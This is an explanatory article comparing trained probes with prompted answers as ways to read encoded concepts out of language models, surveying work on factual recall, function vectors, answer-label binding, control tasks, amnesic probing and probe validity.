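# How language models read out encoded concepts: trained probes compared with prompts

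## What it means to read a concept out of a language model

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer until they determine the next word. The activations often carry information about the text that nobody asked for, such as whether a statement is true or which person in a sentence a verb refers to. An encoded concept is a property that someone can recover from the activations, and a readout is any procedure for recovering it. This article compares two readouts. A prompted readout is the model's own answer when a user asks for the concept. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the concept from the activations, without changing the model.

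Probes do much better than prompts on many tasks, and researchers disagree about why. Most of their evidence comes from open models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, since a probe needs access to activations, which commercial services generally do not expose.

### A probe that succeeds where the prompt fails

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, ran both readouts on 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo. A specialist had marked the sets of phrases in each sermon that echo one another in form and meaning, such as (in translation) "health might be wounded" and "life might die". The task is to take one phrase from a set, the anchor, and rank other phrases from the same sermon so that the anchor's true partners come first.

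The score is mean average precision. For each true partner in an anchor's ranked list, it computes the fraction of phrases up to and including that partner that are true partners. It averages those fractions for each anchor, then averages the results over all anchors. A perfect ranking scores 1. A second task used 872 short English stories that each illustrate a proverb, and the goal was to find the other stories that illustrate the same proverb as the anchor.

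| Readout | Rhetorical parallels (sermons) | Narrative parallels (stories) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of Llama 3.2 1B activations, no training | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Distance between the phrases, no language model | 0.98 | not applicable |
| Prompted Llama, 1B | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompted Llama, 8B | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Prompted GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prompted Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

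McGovern and colleagues interpret the sermon column as a fivefold gap between what the small 1B model encodes and what it can express. The prompted result is worse than that suggests, because the model was guessing. Each prompt listed 20 candidates with one true partner among them, and ordering them at random gives an expected average precision of about 0.18 (the mean of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20). Pairwise accuracy, the share of true–false pairs that the model put in the right order, was 0.47, where guessing gives 0.5.

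The probe's score of 0.93 may partly reflect how close together the phrases are. Augustine's parallel phrases usually stand next to each other, and a ranker given only the number of tokens between two phrases scores 0.98 (third row of the table). Adding the activations to the distance leaves the score at 0.98. The probe had access to information about distance because the researchers ran the model over each whole sermon before extracting each phrase's activations, which therefore carry traces of position and neighbouring text. Probes on the first three layers, where a model has done little processing of meaning, already score about 0.73 to 0.75.

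The prompts were designed to remove the positional cue. They shuffled the candidates, gave only 50 tokens of context, and asked for a score from 0 to 10 for every candidate, with reasons for the top three, in a fixed output format. The probe had also been trained on labelled examples of which pairs the specialist counted as parallel. The two readouts therefore had different information, and the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 combines the effects of at least three things: the positional cue, the probe's training set, and whatever the model encodes but cannot express. A probe on the activations from the shuffled prompt would have separated these effects.

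GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.90 and 0.91 from the shuffled prompts, so the text in the prompt is enough to solve the task. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the open models fail to use knowledge they have. The large models' success doesn't support that conclusion, because a model with one billion parameters may lack the knowledge that the large models have.

On the stories, the prompted Llama models were again no better than guessing, with pairwise accuracies of 0.49 and 0.45. Their score of 0.35 is what guessing produces when a list contains several correct answers. The probe and prompt therefore only appear to agree in the story column, though McGovern and colleagues take this agreement as support for probing.

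Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison by testing both readouts on the same 920 user requests. Each readout had to identify whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs any computation, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. A request counted as correct only if all three answers were right. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 94% and the prompt 68%. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the difference ranged from 25 to 38 percentage points. On Llama, the probe alone was right on 29.6% of requests and the prompt alone on 3.6%.

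The training labels explain some of the probe's advantage over the prompt. The probe learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained written definitions and four worked examples. A classifier that only counts words, without a language model, also beat the prompt, reaching 83% after training on the same 1,600 requests. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the word counter fell to 39% and the Llama probe to 60%, so the probe was using more than vocabulary. Choo and colleagues add that a different prompt might do better than theirs.

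This article uses "probe–prompt gap" to mean the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers on the same items, a quantity defined in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026). A positive gap needs explaining, and the explanation depends on what happens between an activation and an answer.

### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model then looks up a vector for each token. In models of the sizes discussed here, that vector has roughly one to five thousand entries.

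Each token position keeps its own running vector, the residual stream. A model has a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

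x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads. A head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the current position's vector. This lets the vector at the end of a question hold facts about its beginning. The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It compares the vector with many learned patterns and adds an associated vector for each match. Some researchers compare this to looking up entries in a memory.

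After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks or samples every token it outputs, including those in a prompted answer, from these probabilities.

A prompted readout can use the text that the model writes or compare the probabilities of the possible answers, and the two methods can give different results. Millière recounts an exchange over GPT-3 from 2023 and 2024. One group asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical and found low accuracy and a bias towards "yes". A second group paired each of the same sentences with a near-identical one of opposite grammaticality and compared the probabilities that language models assigned to them. The models then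 scored at or near the ceiling on most of the constructions. Millière explains that, to answer the direct question, a model must be sensitive to grammar, have learned what "grammatical" means, and be able to put its own sensitivity into words.

### How a probe works

Probing rests on the idea that a model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. To find such a direction, a researcher can average the activations for a set of true statements, average those for a set of false ones, and subtract. The dot product of this difference with the activation for a new statement roughly measures where that statement falls between the two groups.

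A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights with the same number of entries, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Geometrically, w·h + b = 0 is a flat boundary through activation space, w points at right angles to it, and b sets where it lies.

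To train the probe, a researcher runs the frozen model over the labelled texts, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which is largest for confident mistakes, plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because an activation has thousands of entries and a training set may have only hundreds of examples, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

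A probe must be tested on items that don't closely resemble its training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, train probes on activations from step-by-step answers. Activations from the same answer are very similar, so they keep all the activations from a question together in either the training data or the test data. McGovern and colleagues needed a probe for pairs of phrases, so theirs takes as input both phrases' vectors, their difference and their entry-by-entry product, and is trained to score true partners above false ones. Their result of 0.93 comes from a small neural network on these inputs, and the linear version reached 0.91.

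A researcher also has to choose which layer to probe. Most train one probe per layer and keep the best. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Choo and colleagues found their three facts most readable at layers 14, 7 and 16. Researchers should choose the layer using separate validation data, as Choo and colleagues did, because the best of 32 scores on the test items will be high partly by luck. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) take the best score over all layers and several token positions on only 48 items, and they acknowledge that this inflates the score.

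Researchers usually read activations at the last token of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons: attention at that position has had access to the whole prompt, the model has not yet written anything that could leak its answer into the activations, and a single matrix multiplication turns the activation vector at the last layer into the logits of the first answer token. The paper also cautions that a successful probe leaves open whether the model uses the direction it finds, and other research has developed tests for this.

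The model's answer step turns out to be nearly the same kind of object as a probe. Take a prompt that calls for YES or NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write the answer margin, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, as

m = u·h

where h is now the final activation and u is the unembedding vector for YES minus the one for NO. If the model may only choose between these two tokens, the probability of YES is sigmoid(m), which is the probe's formula with u in place of w and no b. The two differ in where the direction comes from and what it can reach. A researcher fits w to labelled examples of one concept, at any layer. Training fixed u long before anyone asked the question, u must serve every question with a YES or NO answer, and it sees only the last layer.

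### Tools for following a concept through the model

The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, normalises it as the model would at the end, multiplies it by the unembedding and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Unlike a probe, it needs no training, so its result cannot come from labelled data. The lens is weaker in the middle layers. Lu and colleagues point out that training fits the unembedding to the final layer and doesn't push earlier layers to match it, so a poor score in a middle layer may mean only that the concept is encoded in a format the unembedding doesn't fit.

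Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, then runs the model on a second input and overwrites the activation at the chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the answer changes, the saved activation caused the change, because everything else in the second run was the same. Mehrafarin and Konstas took activations from step-by-step solutions and patched them into runs where the model had to answer immediately. Averaged across 25 reasoning tasks, 17% of the patches produced the right answer on Llama 3.1 8B and 28% did on Qwen 2.5 7B.

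Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and the researcher observes how the output changes. If the model itself uses a probe's direction to represent the concept, adding that direction should change the answer. Too large an α can ruin the text, which Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid by rotating the activation towards a direction while keeping its length. With a separate direction for each question, they raised Llama 3.1 8B's mean accuracy on immediate answers from 46% to 85%. But they needed the correct answers to build those directions, and using one averaged direction per task left accuracy at 46%. The experiment therefore shows that a helpful direction exists for most questions, but not that the model could find it unaided.

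AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy can mislead when one class dominates. Only 17% of the Llama patches succeeded, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 83% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. The actual probes had an average AUC of 0.84. AUC also doesn't depend on the cut-off between YES and NO. If a model answers YES to everything but has larger margins for the true cases than for the false ones, its margin has a high AUC even though its answers don't distinguish the two.

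### Four explanations of the gap

Researchers have offered four main explanations for a probe that succeeds where the prompt fails:

- The probe finds more than the model uses: it picks up a pattern in the activations, such as the distance between two phrases, that plays no part in producing the answer.
- The answer step loses the concept, as Villuri and colleagues argue for a model of 0.6 billion parameters whose margins rank the cases well but all fall on the YES side of the cut-off.
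- The output does not read the form in which the model holds the concept, a possibility that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raises in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by separating the representations a model can put into words from the rest of its activity.
- A competing answer wins or the concept arrives too late, as when a model reads "John promised Mary to leave" and names Mary, the nearest noun, as the one who is leaving, although a probe on the same model recovers John.

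## How a prompt gets a stored concept into the answer

Three of the four explanations place the failure somewhere between the encoded concept and the answer, so judging them requires knowing how a model normally gets from one to the other. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for simple facts, such as completing "The capital city of England is" with "London".

### Recalling a fact in three steps

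Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed an account that later researchers treat as the standard picture. They studied two models that are now old, GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), on about 1,200 prompts each. Every prompt contains a subject, such as England, and a relation, such as "capital city of". The next word is the attribute, here London. On their account, the model recalls it as follows:

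1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, the vector at the subject's last token gains many facts about the subject, mostly from the feed-forward layers.
2. **Relation transfer.** Attention moves information about the relation to the last position ("is"), where the model will produce its next token.
3. **Extraction.** In later layers, attention heads at the last position attend to the subject and write the matching attribute into the last position's vector.

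To test enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the output of attention layers instead cut it by less than 30%.

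The evidence for relation transfer comes from attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. Geva and colleagues blocked several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), because information could bypass a single blocked layer. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. This second drop peaked in earlier layers than the first, whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject's information does.

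To study extraction, the researchers applied the logit lens to what each attention layer adds at the last position. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one of these additions had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31% for the feed-forward layers. The attention heads do more than copy from the subject's vector, where the lens ranked the answer about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 tokens, at the moment of extraction. Someone applying the lens to the word "England" could easily miss London while the model was retrieving it.

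Attention heads also store some of the knowledge. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked the subject to the attribute. The model's readout can therefore add information that a probe on the subject's vector wouldn't find. But Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account can't show which step fails when a model gets a prompt wrong.

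Newer work keeps the outline of this account but complicates each step. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers matter more than feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, the reverse of the GPT result. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), the layers that enrich the subject are partly interchangeable and not next to one another, so an experiment that disables one block of neighbouring layers can miss part of the process. When the relation follows the subject, as in "England's capital city is", the model can also retrieve facts at the relation words and at the last position.

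Models recall facts that change over time by more than one route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) tested four open models on questions that specify a date. On one route, the date changes the vector at the subject's last token, and attention heads then read the right answer from it. On the other, the last position attends to the date directly, and the feed-forward layers there use it to make the right answer more likely. The two contributions add up, and the models use both for most questions. A probe on the subject can detect only the information that passes through the subject. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other evidence that recall adds together the effects of several mechanisms.

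### When the model's own readout resembles a probe

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what computation turns a subject into an answer. They treated everything between the subject's vector s, in an intermediate layer, and the final vector o at the last position as a single function. They then tested whether a linear map approximates it:

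o ≈ Ws + b

Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b. To find W, Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. They averaged it over eight examples of the relation, such as eight countries and their capitals, and scaled the result up by a constant because the derivatives underestimated how far o moves. To find b, they computed o minus the unscaled Jacobian times s for each example and averaged the results. The J-lens also uses averaged Jacobians, but to measure effects on any later token rather than to represent one relation.

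Combining this map with the unembedding shows how close it is to a probe. If u is the unembedding vector for "London", and we ignore the normalisation before the unembedding, the logit for London is

u·o ≈ u·(Ws + b) = (Wᵀu)·s + u·b

This approximation has the same form as a linear probe, w·h + b. Where it holds, the model's later layers behave like a linear probe on the subject's vector. The weights come from the model's training and the prompt, not from labelled examples.

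For 48% of the 47 relations tested, the linear map produced the same next token as the full model for a majority of subjects. Most of the results come from GPT-J. The approximation was worst for the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched the model on more than 6% of companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations whose answers are names of people or companies have too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* also reports that a relation's range of possible answers predicts how well probes perform.

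A map could match the model's answers without describing anything the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues therefore ran it backwards. To change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they added

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to his vector, where o′ is the final vector that the model computes for a guitarist, Cat Stevens. They used an approximate inverse, since W is hard to invert exactly. On the relations they plotted in detail, this edit worked about as well as replacing Davis's vector with Stevens's. That is good evidence that the linear part of the computation affects the answer.

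They also used the maps to recover facts that the model did not output. They wrote 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top token was the true answer for 2% of these prompts. Applying the relation's map to the last mention of the subject gave the true answer as the top token for 54%. When the prompt stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly, the top token was the true answer for 3% of prompts without the map and 63% with it.

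These are large gaps between what a readout recovers and what the model outputs, with no trained classifier involved. The researchers chose facts that GPT-J gave correctly without the distraction, so the gaps don't show that it is unable to state them. "Oslo" is also a sensible continuation of a text that repeats itself, and it's what the instruction asked for, so the fact remained encoded in a context that called for a different output.

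In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each of these maps to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties that several relations share. For example, the map from a capital city to its country and the map from a food to its country both extract a general "country of" property. A probe trained on capitals might likewise be reading a broader property than its labels suggest.

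### How a prompt selects the operation

A model can use its vector for "England" to produce many answers, including the country's capital, language and continent. A probe is trained to read out one kind of answer, whereas the prompt determines which kind a model produces. Examples can indicate that the answer should be a capital without any instruction, as in "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, England →".

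Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model compresses such examples into one vector. They ran a model on the examples followed by a dummy query and an arrow, and saved that last arrow's vector at an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on a new query and an arrow, without the examples, and replaced the arrow's vector with the saved one. Since the dummy query differed from the new one, the saved vector could encode the task but not the answer to the new query.

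They tried this on 18 tasks, including naming capitals, with models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the transplanted vector in place of the examples, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they reached with the examples, compared with 10% to 20% when they had neither. The vector could also override examples of a different task. When the examples put verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task that called for the "-ing" form, the model gave the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time.

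Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified attention heads that carry information about the task. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with good examples of a task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which demonstrate no rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector.

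Adding the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, made the models perform the task without examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capital-city vector added, it named Amsterdam.

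The logit lens decodes the capital-city vector into "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so the vector partly encodes the type of answer required. It also carries other information. When Todd and colleagues built new vectors to match the top 100 tokens, accuracy fell from 83% to 58% on capitals and from 71% to 6% on capitalising words. Adding a function vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers after it still have to carry out the operation.

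An experiment by Todd and colleagues separates selecting an operation from having the knowledge to perform it. Given ten examples of the task, GPT-J could read a list of countries and give the capital of the last one 32% of the time. Todd and colleagues then built a vector for this task from simpler ones. They added the vectors for copying the last item and for giving the first item's capital, then subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the combined vector and no examples, accuracy was 60%. GPT-J had therefore stored many of the capitals it failed to give when prompted with examples, and the examples hadn't selected the right operation. When the task was to translate the last item into French, however, the corresponding combined vector reached only 6%, against 45% with examples.

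How a model builds such a vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate function vector from each prompt, instead of averaging over many prompts, and scores how well each vector restores the task when there are no examples.

Instructions work somewhat differently from examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and found that the two kinds rely on partly different attention heads, including in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Adding both vectors helped more than adding one. A model that fails on a written instruction might therefore succeed with examples of the same task, and a gap between probes and prompts measured with one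 kind of prompt may not hold for the other.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors also failed to induce tasks in the newer Gemma 3 models. In models where the vectors did work, it found effective ones mainly at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer.

A model can select the right operation and still fail to carry it out. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), researchers gave Gemma 2 2B sequences that follow an abstract pattern, such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time, and a function vector raised this to 86%. When the researchers also disabled nine retrieval heads at the last position, accuracy fell to 13%, even though the vector was still present. The researchers caused this failure themselves, so it shows that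 a model can fail this way, but not that prompts usually fail for this reason.

### Attaching the answer to a label

Many evaluations require a letter as the answer instead of a word. If the options are "(A) Oslo" and "(B) London", a model that has retrieved London still has to output B.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was the first paper to trace this step in a large model, Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters. It described two groups of attention heads. Content gatherers attend from the last position to the text of the correct option and bring back information about it. Correct letter heads use this information to attend to that option's letter and copy it towards the output. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that this evidence came from one task and one model, and that the pattern held less well for labels other than A to D.

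Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes to predict the winning option from earlier positions in the prompt. They used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on four-option school science questions. The probes already succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the request for an answer.

Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters, kept the option texts in the same order, and applied the same probes without retraining. At the line break, the probes still identified the position of the winning text but no longer identified its letter. In the late layers at the answer prompt, they identified the letter but not the position. The researchers conclude that the models choose an option by its place in the list and attach the letter later.

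They also used activation patching to check whether these signals affect the answer, replacing only the part of the activation that the probe reads. This had a large effect at the opening bracket just before the letter, but almost none at the line break after the options, even though a probe could recover the winner there. The first explanation predicts this pattern, though the model might also use the same information at the line break along directions that the probe didn't find.

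Another of their tests suggests that some binding happens earlier. They trained a probe to judge whether each option was correct, and patched the probe's single direction at the line break after that option. When they matched options by letter between the two runs, the patch restored 75% to 87% of the lost logit for the right letter in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. When they matched options by text, it restored almost nothing, and in one Llama test it pushed the answer the wrong way. The correctness signal at each option therefore has some connection to the letter.

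*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes attention heads that attend to an option's text, read a marker of the option's identity already there, and write the choice into the residual stream.

These studies all use multiple-choice labels. YES and NO answers need a similar step, since a model asked whether Oslo is the capital of England has to turn a mismatch into NO. In some models, the binding between mismatch and NO can flip sign. The results for letter labels make such a step plausible but don't show which attention heads perform it.

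### The two readouts compared

| | Probe | Prompted readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it reads | A layer and position that the researcher picks | The last position, after attention has moved the concept there |
| What it looks for | One concept, fixed when the researcher trains the probe | Whatever the instructions or examples select |
| How it computes the answer | Usually one linear map | All the remaining layers, which are close to linear for some relations only |
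| What it produces | A probability for the concept | A token, such as "London", "B" or "YES", chosen over all others |

A prompted readout can fail in more ways than a trained probe. Attention may not deliver the concept, the prompt may select the wrong operation, or the model may attach the wrong label. The steps also have to finish in order within a fixed number of layers, so a two-step question can fail if the first result arrives too late for the second step to use it.

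How many of these steps a probe skips depends on where the researcher places it. A probe on the word "England" skips nearly all of them, while one in a late layer at the last token skips only the final ones. Comparing the two can help locate a failure. If London is readable at "England" but not at the last token, extraction probably failed. If it's readable at both and the model still answers wrongly, the problem is probably nearer the output. Researchers who probe only the last token can't make this comparison.

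Prompting also has an advantage, because the model's remaining layers can perform computations that a linear probe cannot. GPT-J answered correctly about the chief executives of 69 companies, but linear maps from the companies' vectors almost always failed on them. On such a relation, a prompt could do better than a probe, making the probe–prompt gap negative. However, Hernandez and colleagues fitted their maps to only eight examples, and a probe with more training data might do better.

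## The view that probes find more than the model uses

On this view, when a probe outperforms a prompt, the gap comes from the probe rather than from knowledge the model fails to express. The labelled examples used to train a probe can teach it the task even if the model never learned it. The probe may also follow a cue that correlates with the concept, such as the distance between phrases in Augustine's sermons. Or the concept may be in the activations, left over from an earlier step, but no later layer uses it.

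Some evidence for the last possibility comes from small models trained on artificial languages, where researchers know exactly what the model has to track. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* examined transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes recovered the nesting depth, the most recent unclosed bracket and a measure of distance, but interventions showed that these signals play different causal roles.

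### Ruling out a probe that learned the task

This argument dates from the late 2010s, when researchers trained probes to recover parts of speech from early language models. Many took a high score as evidence that the model had learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019) objected that the probe might have learned the parts of speech from its own training labels. They proposed also training the same kind of probe on a control task.

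The control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always be a 1 and "run" always a 0. Because the labels are random, the language model's representations should not encode them, and a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A high value means the probe predicts the concept much better than it can memorise random labels.

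Mechanistic Validity's *Representational Mode* illustrates the calculation with a linear probe that tells singular subjects from plural ones with 94% accuracy. The probe reaches 51% on random labels, so its selectivity is the difference, 43 percentage points. Suppose a larger probe reaches 96% on the real task and 90% on random labels. Its selectivity is only 6 points, and memorising could account for most of its score. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gives this weakness of trained probes as a reason not to rely on one alone.

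Selectivity doesn't show which property the probe is reading. Random labels for Augustine's phrases would be unrelated to the distance between the phrases. A probe that reads distance would therefore fail the control task, and its selectivity would be high.

### Removing what the probe found

Control tasks also leave open whether the model uses the concept. Elazar and colleagues (2021) addressed this with amnesic probing, which deletes the probe's direction from the activations and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. For a probe with weights w, the edited activation is

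h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

This removes the part of h that lies along w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Every edited activation has w·h′ = 0, so the original probe gives the same output for all inputs. Other directions may still carry the concept, so the researcher trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. If the model's behaviour then changes more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, the model was using something the researcher removed.

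Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarise the result as showing that a property's probe accuracy need not match its importance to the model's task. They also cite later work on two conditions for such a test, which are that the deletion must remove all of the concept and must leave everything else unchanged. Both are hard to meet, because a linear method can miss a copy of the concept that only a nonlinear probe would detect, and deleting one direction also deletes part of any concept whose direction lies close to it.

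*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) ran a version of this test on Minerva-7B, using 25 prompts that the model answered falsely. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction restored the true answer on none of the prompts, while deleting the direction of the false answer's token restored it on 11. The paper concludes that the probe captures a genuine representation, but one that does not influence the mechanism producing the false answers.

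The test does not fully support that conclusion. If the model had been using the probe's direction to tell truth from falsehood, deleting it would have made the model worse at doing so, so there is little reason to expect the correct answer to return. Deleting the false token's direction, by contrast, acts directly on the answer. A more informative test would be to delete the probe's direction on prompts that Minerva answers correctly and count how many it then gets wrong.

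### A probe can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with simple arithmetic why accuracy can't settle what a probe measures. Take a probe that is supposed to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Call that T, and let N, the nuisance, be whether the review praises the food. One score equals T, and another adds half of N:

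| Praises service (T) | Praises food (N) | T | T + 0.5N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have an AUC of 1. But only the second score changes when the food changes and the service stays the same.

Klein measured how often this happens with real probes on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Klein trained the probes on reviews selected so that opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time, then tested them on pairs of reviews in which people had changed the opinion of the food but not of the service. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score after such a rewrite, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two service classes. A value of 0 means the rewrite has no net effect, and a value of 1 means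 it moves the service score as far as a change in the service would.

On Qwen, nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUC, but their sensitivities ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. In another setting, the probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the nuisance variable. Of the 70 probes, 65 were equivalent to the best in AUC, but swapping the subject's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Accuracy did not consistently predict sensitivity, as the rank correlation between them ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

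The main cause was the probe's training data. Words like "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews. When Klein trained probes on a selection of reviews where these words appeared mostly in negative ones, the probes' typical sensitivity to them was 0.12 to 0.17. Under the same training correlation, the typical sensitivity to negation words, which do go with negative reviews in ordinary data, was only 0.05 to 0.06. Training on data without the correlation brought the net effect close to zero in three of the four settings. Some of the effect remained on the restaurant reviews, partly because the model's directions for food and service are similar.

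These results matter for the gap between probes and prompts because test data usually share the correlations of the training data. On such data, a probe that mixes food into its service score is no less accurate for it and may be more accurate. A model prompted to rate only the service doesn't have this advantage. Part of a gap may therefore arise because the probe measures something slightly different from service.

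Klein also found an easy remedy: choosing among probes by their AUC on the reviews where food and service disagree. Combined with deleting the nuisance's direction before training, this reduced the service probe's sensitivity on Qwen from 0.69 to 0.34 and lowered its AUC by 0.007. The restaurant figures are the least certain, because the two language models that screened the rewrites accepted only 41% of them. Klein's method also can't show whether the model uses the concept, because it measures only which features of the text affect the probe's score.

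A simpler check is to train a classifier that never sees the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) did this for an intermediate step in a choice between two actions, a target meant to be hard to look up in the text. A classifier given seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195, while the probe scored 0.020. According to the paper, comparing the probe with chance alone would have been misleading. In other work, a baseline that reads only the text of the model's answer matches the probes.

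### Predicting the activations from the concepts

A probe's accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a concept shapes the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained probes on wav2vec2, a speech model, and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These accuracies can't be compared, because one property may be easier to decode.

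They therefore built an encoding probe, which runs in the opposite direction. It takes known features of the input, such as the speaker, the sound, the word and its grammatical category, and predicts the activation vector from them with a penalised linear regression. Its score is the unexplained variance:

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

The researchers then refit the probe without one group of features. The rise in UV is what that group contributes beyond what all the others contribute.

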